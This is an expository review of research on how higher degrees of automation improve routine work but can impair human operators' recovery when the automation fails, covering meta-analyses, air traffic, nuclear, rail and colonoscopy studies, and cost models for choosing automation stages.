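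The p-value for workload also appears to be wrong. The paper gives a test statistic of −1.284 from 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11, not the published .056. So these experiments do not clearly show that people find their work less demanding as the degree of automation rises.

Tau also has the same weakness as the scores Wickens and Dixon gave to diagnostic aids, because it reflects only whether a difference was significant, not how large it was. Work without automation counts as the lowest degree, so part of the average may come from the difference between having an aid and having none.

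The figure for situation awareness is also hard to interpret because it includes some errors that people made when the automation failed. In some experiments, researchers asked participants about the state of the system, but the team also counted errors such as following wrong advice or overlooking a problem that the automation did not report. Return-to-manual performance covered only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand, so a failure that misled people without shutting the system down could count against situation awareness instead. The robotic-arm experiment, for example, has a tau of −1 for situation awareness and no value for return-to-manual performance.

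Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that no degree of automation is free of risk and that each increase seems to make recovery worse, so they doubted the common advice to choose a medium degree. But their method cannot rule that advice out. If people recovered best from medium automation and equally badly from low and high, recovery would improve from low to medium and worsen from medium to high. The two changes would cancel out and tau would be 0, as if automation made no difference.

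### The boundary between analysis and decision

The team then looked for features that might explain why some experiments showed a larger trade-off than others. Participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the design of the display did not seem to matter. The size of the trade-off seemed to depend on whether the automation only analyzed information (stage 2) or went on to recommend or choose actions (stage 3). For the six experiments that compared conditions on both sides of this boundary, the team reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 for all the experiments.

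The boundary would be useful to designers. For example, a hospital worried about software failures could let the software diagnose patients but leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

However, the −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no value for return-to-manual performance. Both came from Manzey, Onnasch and Juliane Reichenbach in Berlin, and the first two of these also worked on the meta-analysis. Their taus were −1 and −.82. (The figure for routine performance does draw on all six, although the six values in the paper's table average +.74 and not +.68.)

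In a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, participants made decisions with an automated aid, and the researchers measured their accuracy. More automation went with better routine performance (a tau of +.84), better performance on a second task (+.71) and somewhat lower workload (−.33). These results support the claim that crossing the boundary improves routine work. The experiment is one of the four that did not measure a return to manual work, so it cannot show how well people would have managed after losing the aid.

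The two Berlin experiments also account for much of the overall result. Without them, the average tau for return-to-manual performance shrinks from −.34 to −.17 and no longer differs significantly from zero, even in a one-tailed test. The other seven experiments should show a smaller loss if the boundary matters, because none of them crossed it. But something else about the Berlin experiments, such as their task or training, may have made recovery unusually hard. Two experiments from one group are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

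### A larger experiment across the boundary

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues in Australia have since compared automation on either side of the boundary in a much larger sample. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) had 204 students work as air traffic controllers in a simulation. The students accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving it, and had to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

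Half of the students had the lower degree of automation. It highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass each other safely. The student had to judge which pairs would come too close and move one of the aircraft in each. The other half had the higher degree, which automatically found those pairs, moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude, and recorded the change in a log.

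Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total. The automation was 80 percent reliable, handling 24 conflicts correctly and failing on the same six in both groups. In those six, the lower-degree automation did not highlight the pair and the higher-degree automation did not move either aircraft, so the student had to spot the conflict without help.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of these conflicts they resolved (p = .14). The delay could still matter, because one aircraft in the simulation flew at 510 knots and would cover about 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, a third of the minimum separation.

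This is better evidence of slower recovery than the two Berlin experiments alone provide, because it comes from another laboratory and a much larger sample. But it tests only half of the trade-off. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or how well students and automation handled conflicts while the automation worked. The higher degree of automation led to fewer false alarms, in which a student tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict. It also tended to lower workload, but not significantly (p = .08).

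Workload complicates the choice between the two systems. With either system, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they had reported a higher workload than usual in the minutes before it. Less automation leaves more work to do by hand, so an operator who is already overloaded might recover worse with it. A designer who chooses the lower degree of automation to protect recovery has to make sure the extra work does not cancel the benefit.

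The delay might also be longer with automation that rarely fails. The automation in this study failed on one conflict in five, which was often enough to keep the students watching.

### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Most of this evidence comes from students who learned a task shortly before the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. Two tested military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. One of the military groups was working outside its specialty.

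The results of these four experiments look quite different from the rest. Their taus for routine performance were −.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average about +.05, while the student experiments average +.66. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no significant change. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, which also did not change significantly.

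Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little basis for applying the lumberjack effect to complex workplaces. The evidence is thin, as they say, but tau values of 0 do not show that the effect is absent. Experiments with professionals are often small, and the ranking method counts any difference that is not significant as a tie. It may also hide effects that the original researchers saw. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson describe the same air traffic control experiment as showing that the aid improved performance when it was perfect, yet the experiment's tau for routine performance is 0.

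*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also presented new analyses of older experiments in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plant control rooms. Two of the experiments, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures.

In the French experiment, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. This is limited evidence of a benefit with no detectable drawback, because most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the software.

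The dispute came to center on the Norwegian experiment, which used licensed crews. The crews tested a plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and a valve failed to close during the test. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

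### What the nuclear experiment tested

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection is that the automation never failed. The fault was in one of the plant's valves, and the software guiding the crews kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns cases where the aid stops or gives wrong instructions. Software that guides crews through a procedure could well help them deal with a faulty valve too, in which case more automation should not make their performance worse.

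This objection is convincing. Jamieson and Skraaning's own 2018 table gives the experiment a 0 for routine performance and leaves return-to-manual performance blank. Still, the experiment addresses the practical question of whether a crew that follows software step by step might pay less attention to the plant and take longer to notice a faulty valve. It found no sign of this.

The two sides also disagree about whether the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the crews rated how important various measurements of the plant were. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the questionnaire picked up differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment in the same laboratory. That suggests the questionnaire measures something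 real, but not that it measures whether operators know the plant's current state, which they would need to know to take over.

The operators' opinions fit the lumberjack effect. They reported more problems from being outside the control loop as automation increased, and this trend was clearly significant. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more, since the questions addressed the prediction directly. Both positions have some merit, because experienced operators may notice a risk even if it causes no errors in a few scenarios, but people can also feel less involved and perform just as well.

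Finally, just eight crews took part, so a comparison of two conditions had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference was more than one standard deviation of the crew-by-crew differences. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare what the crews gained from automation with what they lost.

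Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in their response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and again warned designers that evidence from complex workplaces is lacking. Wickens and his colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included too few professionals and call the matter open. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what designers should assume in the meantime. Given the delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured, it seems safer to assume that professionals can also recover more slowly when the degree of automation is higher, without assuming that they lose as much as students do.

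### Signallers and a closed platform

The evidence that professionals gain from automation in routine work is better. Balfe and colleagues tested six railway signallers from a large signal box in London, each with at least five years' experience there. In a simulator of their own area, they worked with three arrangements that British signallers already use:

- With manual control, the signaller set the route for every train on a screen.
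- With auto-routes, trains followed fixed paths automatically, and the signaller stepped in when a train had to go elsewhere.
- With Automatic Route Setting, software set the routes from the timetable and decided which train should go first when two trains competed for the same track.

Each arrangement ran for half an hour. After 15 minutes the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it. The simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable over the whole half hour, and the signallers rated their workload on a nine-point scale every two minutes.

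| Average result | Manual control | Auto-routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |

Both automated arrangements gave significantly better performance than manual control, but did not differ significantly from each other. Workload fell with each step up in automation. The platform closure raised workload by almost two points under Automatic Route Setting, compared with about one point under the other arrangements. The increase was larger because the signallers suddenly had to get involved and stop the software from sending trains to the closed platform. Even then, they rated their workload lower than under the other arrangements.

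These results support the claims about routine performance and workload in a realistic job, though with only six people. They do not test recovery, because the software kept running after the platform closed and the signallers never had to take over all of its work. The simulator also gave one score for the whole half hour, so good performance before the closure could hide a poor response to it.

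### A study that would settle the dispute

A decisive study would need professionals doing their usual work in a realistic simulator. Some would use automation that only analyzes information, and others would use automation that also chooses or carries out actions. The researchers would measure how well each group worked while the automation was reliable, then make the automation fail by stopping it or having it give wrong output. Just before the failure, they would pause some of the sessions and ask participants about the current state of the system, such as whether a particular valve was open. They would leave the other sessions uninterrupted because the questions might alert people that something was about to happen.

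If the professionals with more automation worked better before the automation failed and recovered worse afterwards, the lumberjack effect would hold for them. If they recovered equally well, the study could settle the dispute only if it were large enough to rule out a loss in recovery that matters in practice.

The main obstacle is finding enough participants. Each person can experience an unexpected first failure only once, so the researchers would have to compare separate groups. If professionals differed by as much as Griffiths and colleagues' students did, each group would need about 75 people for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. For a job done in crews, that means about 150 crews in total. Balfe and colleagues could get only six signallers because the signal box was short of staff.

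Using existing training sessions would be more practical. The simulator in the London experiment is normally used to train new signallers and assess experienced ones. If several employers added the same unannounced failure to one of these sessions and varied the degree of automation at random, they could collect enough cases over a few years without taking anyone away from work.

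## Why people recover badly, and what helps

Operators recover badly partly because of what automation leaves them to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and cockpits, set out an argument that much later research builds on:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails.
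2. Taking over is harder than ordinary work, because something has usually gone wrong and the operator has to do unusual things to put it right.
3. Operators lose practice at controlling the process because the machine normally does it. They also use their knowledge of the process less often, which makes it harder to recall.
4. Their attention declines too, because nobody can watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
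5. The operator therefore meets the hardest part of the job with less practice and less attention than someone who does the whole job by hand.

Bainbridge uses the task of moving a process to a new setting to show what operators lose without practice. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the process settles quickly, while a beginner keeps overcorrecting, which makes the process swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from clumsy corrections.

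She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have learned how. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge supports some of these steps with studies but does not test the argument as a whole. The argument also does not apply everywhere because, as she notes, a plant that can shut itself down simply and cheaply does not need an operator to rescue it.

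### Three causes of a poor recovery

Researchers often group three causes of poor recovery together as being "out of the loop". Suppose an autopilot disconnects during a descent. A pilot whose attention is elsewhere may take ten seconds to notice. Another may notice at once but not know that the aircraft is already too slow. A third may know exactly what is happening but still fly badly because she last flew by hand six months ago.

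| What the operator lacks | How fast it goes | How fast it comes back | Stages most likely to cause the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Minutes on a quiet watch, longer where trust builds up slowly | Seconds, once something alerts the operator | Stages 1 and 2, where silence suggests that all is well, and stage 3, where advice can replace a look at the data |
| Knowledge of the current state | Minutes | Minutes, or up to half an hour in a complex plant | Stages 3 and 4, where the operator no longer chooses or acts |
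| Skill | Months or years | Probably weeks or months of practice | Whichever stage the operator used to perform |

The last column is partly inference, because few experiments measure the three causes separately. Researchers could separate them by giving some pilots only a warning just before a failure, and others both a warning and a full briefing on the aircraft's state. If the warning alone restored good performance, the problem was attention. If pilots also needed the briefing, they had lost track of the aircraft's state. Any weakness that remained after the briefing would probably come from a lack of skill.

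### Attention

Even a conscientious operator can tire of an uneventful screen and lose focus. Operators may also look elsewhere because they have learned that the automation is nearly always right, which is complacency if its reliability does not justify so little checking. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens traces automation bias to a similar lapse, in which people follow advice without looking at the data behind it.

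In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible growths on the video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which viewers' eyes traveled significantly less far across colonoscopy videos when they had such software. They seem to have searched less of the picture themselves. A good aid justifies some reduction in searching, so this is not necessarily complacency. But if the software misses a growth, a viewer who has stopped searching is less likely to find it.

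Asking operators whether they trust the automation is a poor way to detect complacency. Wickens reports that trust and dependence are often only weakly correlated. An overloaded operator may depend on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check it, while someone who enjoys a task may do it by hand despite trusting the machine.

### Knowledge of the current state

Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides taking in the readings, they worked out what would happen next and what they would do about it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation starts without that preparation.

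In Endsley and Kaber's game with colored boxes, students who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse when the automation stopped, even within a ten-minute run. Skill does not fade that fast, so lack of practice cannot explain the difference. The students may have lost track of the game, or they may have been slow to notice that the automation had stopped.

People may also recover better if they chose the actions themselves. Bainbridge thought that operators who follow advice react more slowly and with less coordination than those who work out the sequence themselves. She did not test this, and later evidence is mixed. In the box game, students had higher situation awareness when the computer selected the actions, which does not suggest that choosing helps. Griffiths and colleagues' students resolved missed conflicts sooner if they had been choosing how to separate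 the aircraft themselves. However, those students also had to look at every highlighted pair, so better attention could explain some or all of their advantage.

Operators are also poor judges of how much they know. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness barely matched objective measurements. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true at different times, because Autopilot frees a driver to look around or to daydream. A driver who does not realize that she has lost track has no reason to check the road more carefully before something goes wrong.

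### Skill and the colonoscopy study

The most discussed recent evidence on lost skill also comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months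 before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

| Period | Software | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms. Advanced adenomas matter more, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they are too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

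Other things changed besides the doctors' exposure to AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been working faster on a different mix of patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. Zhou considers this an important gap and thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest drop, 12.1 points. Some of that drop may be chance, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

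The results with the software on add to the doubt. In randomized trials, such software typically raises the detection rate by about 8 points, but here the rate with software was no higher than the rate before anyone had it. Harder cases or hurried examinations would lower the later rates both with and without the software. But lost skill could also lower both, since a doctor still has to bring a growth into view before the software can mark it, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

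Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 27.6 years of experience and still did almost half of their examinations without the software, so they probably did not forget how to search in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the colonoscopy result was due to reduced attention that carried over into unaided work.

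Other studies of colonoscopy have not found a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, describes three years of data on more than 4,700 matched examinations at one center. Doctors who already had high detection rates got better at unaided work after the software arrived, and those with low rates did not change. The research team included developers of the software, which is a reason for caution. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) also cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

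Studies of pilots give better evidence that skills fade without use. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study in which 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience did. The paper also cites a study which found that pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. This suggests that brief hand flying may not be enough to maintain those thinking skills if the computer still does the navigation.

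### Showing what the automation is doing

The Boeing 747 crew that missed a failing engine might have noticed it earlier if a display had shown how much the autopilot was compensating. Researchers call automation transparent if it shows operators what it is doing and why. A transparent aid might also display its confidence in its advice or the raw data it used.

Wickens gives the example of a cockpit display with two target altitudes, one from the flight computer and one the pilot has dialed in. The display highlights the target the autopilot is following. A pilot who has dialed in 25,000 feet can then see that the aircraft will first level off at 3,500 feet, and does not mistake this for a fault.

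Transparency has the strongest evidence of any remedy here. Wickens counted 15 studies of transparency. Twelve found that it reduced the harm from an automation failure, and none found that it increased the harm. He calls it a possible "free lunch" because, unlike a lower degree of automation, it does not require giving up help with routine work. But this count does not show how large the benefit was.

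van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and reached a more cautious conclusion. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and the display, however, and about half the experiments were military. The review supports transparency in general, but its conclusions concern overall performance and not specifically recovery from failures, so it only partly confirms Wickens's count.

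Transparency also has drawbacks. Extra information takes up space on the screen and can distract the operator, so Wickens advises designers to keep it simple. Bainbridge adds that for operators to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that people can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. This is particularly difficult with machine learning because, as Endsley points out, even the developers of such a system often do not know which features of a situation it uses. A display also cannot help an operator who has stopped looking at it or no longer has the skill to act on it.

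### Training that includes failures

An operator's first automation failure is especially dangerous because the operator may not believe the automation can fail. Wickens therefore recommends that people experience a failure during training, arguing that they learn more reliably from experience than from a description. For example, a hospital could let doctors practice with software that occasionally names the wrong drug, then show them which errors they accepted.

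This is plausible, but Wickens offers much less evidence for it than for transparency. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even among experts. Failure training might teach people to expect the automation to stop without teaching them to question advice that looks reasonable.

Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach operators how a process behaves, but that they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for finding a problem instead of responses to particular faults. She warned against deliberately making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors are safer in a training session,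 where they do no harm and trainees can learn afterwards which errors were deliberate.

### Regular manual practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators may welcome the manual control. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

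Regulators already require practice in some jobs. Gan and Gan report that a licensed US reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. A US airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often they did.

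The main drawback of manual practice is worse routine performance while it lasts. The London signallers kept to the timetable less well by hand than with automation, so an hour of manual practice on a busy line could delay trains. Practicing in quiet periods would cause less disruption but would not prepare people for a difficult takeover. Simulators avoid the delays but take staff away from their work.

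### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan propose choosing the share of errors that staff must be able to catch without automation, then working out the practice needed to reach it. Counting hours of practice does not show whether people have kept enough skill. In their model, an organization's staff check work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. Their skill fades over time, and practice and training restore it at a cost.

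A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is working. An organization that weighs the cost of practice against the expected harm from missed errors will therefore pay for less practice. Gan and Gan simulated this with three checkers.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
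|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

This resembles the lumberjack effect but does not involve complacency or lost situation awareness. The organization expects the loss of skill and accepts it. These figures come from a model, not measurements. The model also assumes that staff and the checker contribute independent evidence, but real people may miss the same errors as the software.

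To measure skill, Gan and Gan use a standard index of how well people distinguish errors from correct work:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. Staff who catch half of all errors and wrongly reject 5 percent of correct work have a *d′* of 1.645. To catch 90 percent of errors while still wrongly rejecting 5 percent of correct work, they would need a *d′* of about 2.93. In the model, ability is the square of *d′*, because the squares add when people combine independent sources of evidence. By that measure, catching 90 percent of errors requires about three times as much ability as catching half (8.56 against 2.71).

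The organization also needs a reserve to cover the time before new training takes effect:

$$\text{skill needed at the start} = \frac{\text{skill required throughout}}{q^{L-1}}$$

*q* is the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* is the number of periods before new training helps. If staff lose 10 percent of their skill each month and new training takes four months to help, they need to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the required skill. Staff who start with exactly the required skill fall to 73 percent of it by the last month before the training helps.

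In the model, holding such a reserve, so that staff could always catch at least half of the errors, added nothing to the organization's costs with the weak and medium checkers, but about 15 percent with the strong one. Testing also takes effort, because even with 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, the estimate of *d′* would have a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to reveal a large shortfall, but not the loss from a single month without practice.

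### Changing the degree of automation during the work

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the operator's state. It might take over more when an air traffic controller is overloaded and hand work back when the controller has little to do. The system could estimate workload from the number of aircraft, the controller's response times, or measurements such as eye movements. In principle, handing work back keeps controllers involved during quiet periods and gives them some chance to practice. Griffiths and colleagues found that students missed more conflicts when their workload was unusually high, which is a reason to provide help at those times.

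The extra help has to relieve the task that is overloading the operator. A drone operator struggling to watch four camera feeds gains little if the automation takes over the steering. The operator also has to keep track of which tasks the machine is currently doing, and each change risks leaving a task that neither is doing. The system also needs a reliable measure of the operator's state, because an operator may respond slowly from boredom or from overload, and these call for opposite changes.

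Adaptive automation takes over most when the operator is busiest, so if it fails then, it returns the most work to someone who is already overloaded. Practice during quiet periods may not prepare the operator for this. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, recommends that users, rather than the system, control when they take part and how closely they oversee the work. This avoids surprise changes, but it relies on people to recognize that they have lost track, which Endsley's evidence suggests they do badly.

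### When recovery would come too late

Some failures happen too fast for these remedies to work. Bainbridge concluded that if a failure unfolds within seconds, designers have to provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. When there is slightly more time, operators can first stabilize the process with a few thoroughly rehearsed actions while they work out what has happened.

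Organizations that check work have more options, because they can often delay a decision or bring in a second checker. They can also treat more cases as suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the strong checker first failed, staff who had relied on it caught 21.5 percent of errors if they accepted false alarms on 5 percent of correct work, and 50.6 percent if they accepted them on 20 percent. That would hold up four times as much correct work, which may be acceptable for a day but not for a month.

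## Calculating which stage is worth its cost

A designer choosing a stage of automation has to weigh the work it saves against the harm from errors that nobody catches in time. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a procedure for this in the same paper that set out the four stages:

1. Propose which stages to automate, and at what level.
2. Predict how the design will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and change it if the effects are unacceptable. These are the primary criteria.
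3. Check how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost. These are the secondary criteria, to which Raja Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) adds how easily the automation fits in with other systems.
4. Repeat the checks after every change to the design.

Suppose a hospital proposes software that automatically cancels a drug when a patient's potassium is too high. At step 2, the hospital realizes that doctors would lose track of what their patients are taking, so it has the software recommend the cancellation and wait for approval. At step 3, the hospital finds that the software can't recognize damaged blood samples, so it adds a recommendation to repeat the test. But repeat tests mean more messages, and busy doctors might start approving them without reading them, so the hospital has to go back to step 2.

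Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, turned similar criteria into a scoring rubric for AI tools and tried it on three scientific tasks. Their criteria include how much a task varies, how much it depends on knowledge experts have never written down, and whether people enjoy doing it. Such a list makes it harder to overlook something important, but it does not settle a choice when the criteria conflict. For example, a task may have high stakes, which is a reason to leave decisions to a person, but also more cases than people can handle, which is a reason to automate them. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that qualitative discussion cannot settle whether the person or the computer should have authority, and that designers need mathematical models and experiments.

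### Comparing a person with a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, which is the average result over many cases. The comparison needs the probability that a failure is present, the rates at which the person and the machine miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong responses. One way to write it is as the average loss from errors:

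$$L = P\,m\,K_m + (1-P)\,f\,K_f$$

*P* is the probability of a failure, *m* is the chance of missing one, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. *K*ₘ is how much worse a miss is than a hit, and *K*_f is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection. The designer calculates *L* for the person and for the machine and chooses whichever has the smaller *L*.

In the earlier potassium example, 2 percent of results were dangerous, and the software missed 10 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose a technician who reads every result misses 20 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless ones. In 1,000 tests, the software misses two fewer dangerous results than the technician and raises about 39 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss does more than about 20 times as much harm as a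 false alarm. If dangerous results were ten times rarer, a miss would have to do more than about 200 times as much harm. The same software could therefore be worth using in a hospital's intensive care unit but not in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies this kind of reasoning to an operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty. Inspecting a container that is empty costs 750 shekels, and starting to clean one that still holds milk costs 5,040. At these costs, an inspection is worthwhile only if the chance that milk remains is above about 13 percent. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees with it, that chance is about 0.003 percent. The alert is so accurate that the operator should start cleaning even when he suspects it is wrong. The paper puts the operator's measurable responsibility for the outcome at zero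 because his judgment never changes the best action.

### An invented example with three stages

To compare stages, a designer also needs to know how often the operator catches the automation's errors, which depends on how much of the work the operator still does. The following example is invented and much simplified. A city office decides claims for help with rent, and it can buy software that works at one of three stages:

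- At stage 2 the software compares each claim with the records and points out discrepancies, and a caseworker decides.
- At stage 3 it also recommends approving or refusing the claim.
- At stage 4 it issues the decision itself, and a caseworker can review it afterwards.

The average net value per claim, compared with doing the work by hand, is

$$V = (1-p)B - p(1-r)C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the software is wrong, *B* is the saving in staff time when it is right, *r* is the chance that a caseworker catches an error before it does harm, and *C* is the loss if nobody catches it. A caseworker who catches an error redoes the claim by hand, so the office gains and loses nothing. We assume *C* is $1,000 at every stage.

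| Stage | Saving when right (*B*) | Share of errors caught (*r*) | Net value if *p* is 0.1% | Net value if *p* is 0.6% | Net value if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 | 90% | $1.90 | $1.39 | **$0.98** |
| 3 | $4 | 60% | $3.60 | **$1.58** | −$0.04 |
| 4 | $6 | 20% | **$5.19** | $1.16 | −$2.06 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, for example, stage 4 saves $5.99 (0.999 × $6) and loses $0.80 (0.001 × 0.8 × $1,000). Stage 4 is best at that error rate, stage 3 at 0.6 percent, and stage 2 at 1 percent.

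To find where stage 4 stops being better than stage 3, set their values equal:

$$6(1-p) - 800p = 4(1-p) - 400p$$

This gives *p* = 2/402, or about 0.50 percent. The same calculation for stages 3 and 2 gives 2/302, or about 0.66 percent. Above 2/102, or 1.96 percent, even stage 2 loses money and the office should decide claims by hand. The general formula for the switching point between two stages is

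$$p^{*} = \frac{\Delta B}{\Delta B + \Delta r \, C}$$

where Δ*B* is the extra saving at the later stage and Δ*r* is the drop in the share of errors caught. The extra saving here is $2, while Δ*r* × *C* is $300 or $400, so the switching point is almost inversely proportional to *C*. If an uncaught error cost $10,000, the switching points would be 0.050 and 0.067 percent. The office would need software about ten times as accurate to justify the same stage.

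Stage 3 is best only when the error rate is between 0.50 and 0.66 percent, and the office may not know its rate that precisely. If the software gets six of 1,000 test claims wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 percent, so any of the three stages could be best. Narrowing the interval to 0.08 percentage points either side would take about 36,000 claims with known answers. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) point out in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that people tend to treat very small probabilities as much the same even when they differ greatly, so intuition is a poor substitute for testing.

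### Error rates that vary

The example uses the same error rate for every stage, although errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the error rate is instead 0.25 percent at stage 2, 0.5 percent at stage 3 and 0.75 percent at stage 4, stage 3 is worth $1.98 per claim, while stage 4 loses about 5 cents. If stages 3 and 4 both had an error rate of 0.5 percent, they would be worth almost the same.

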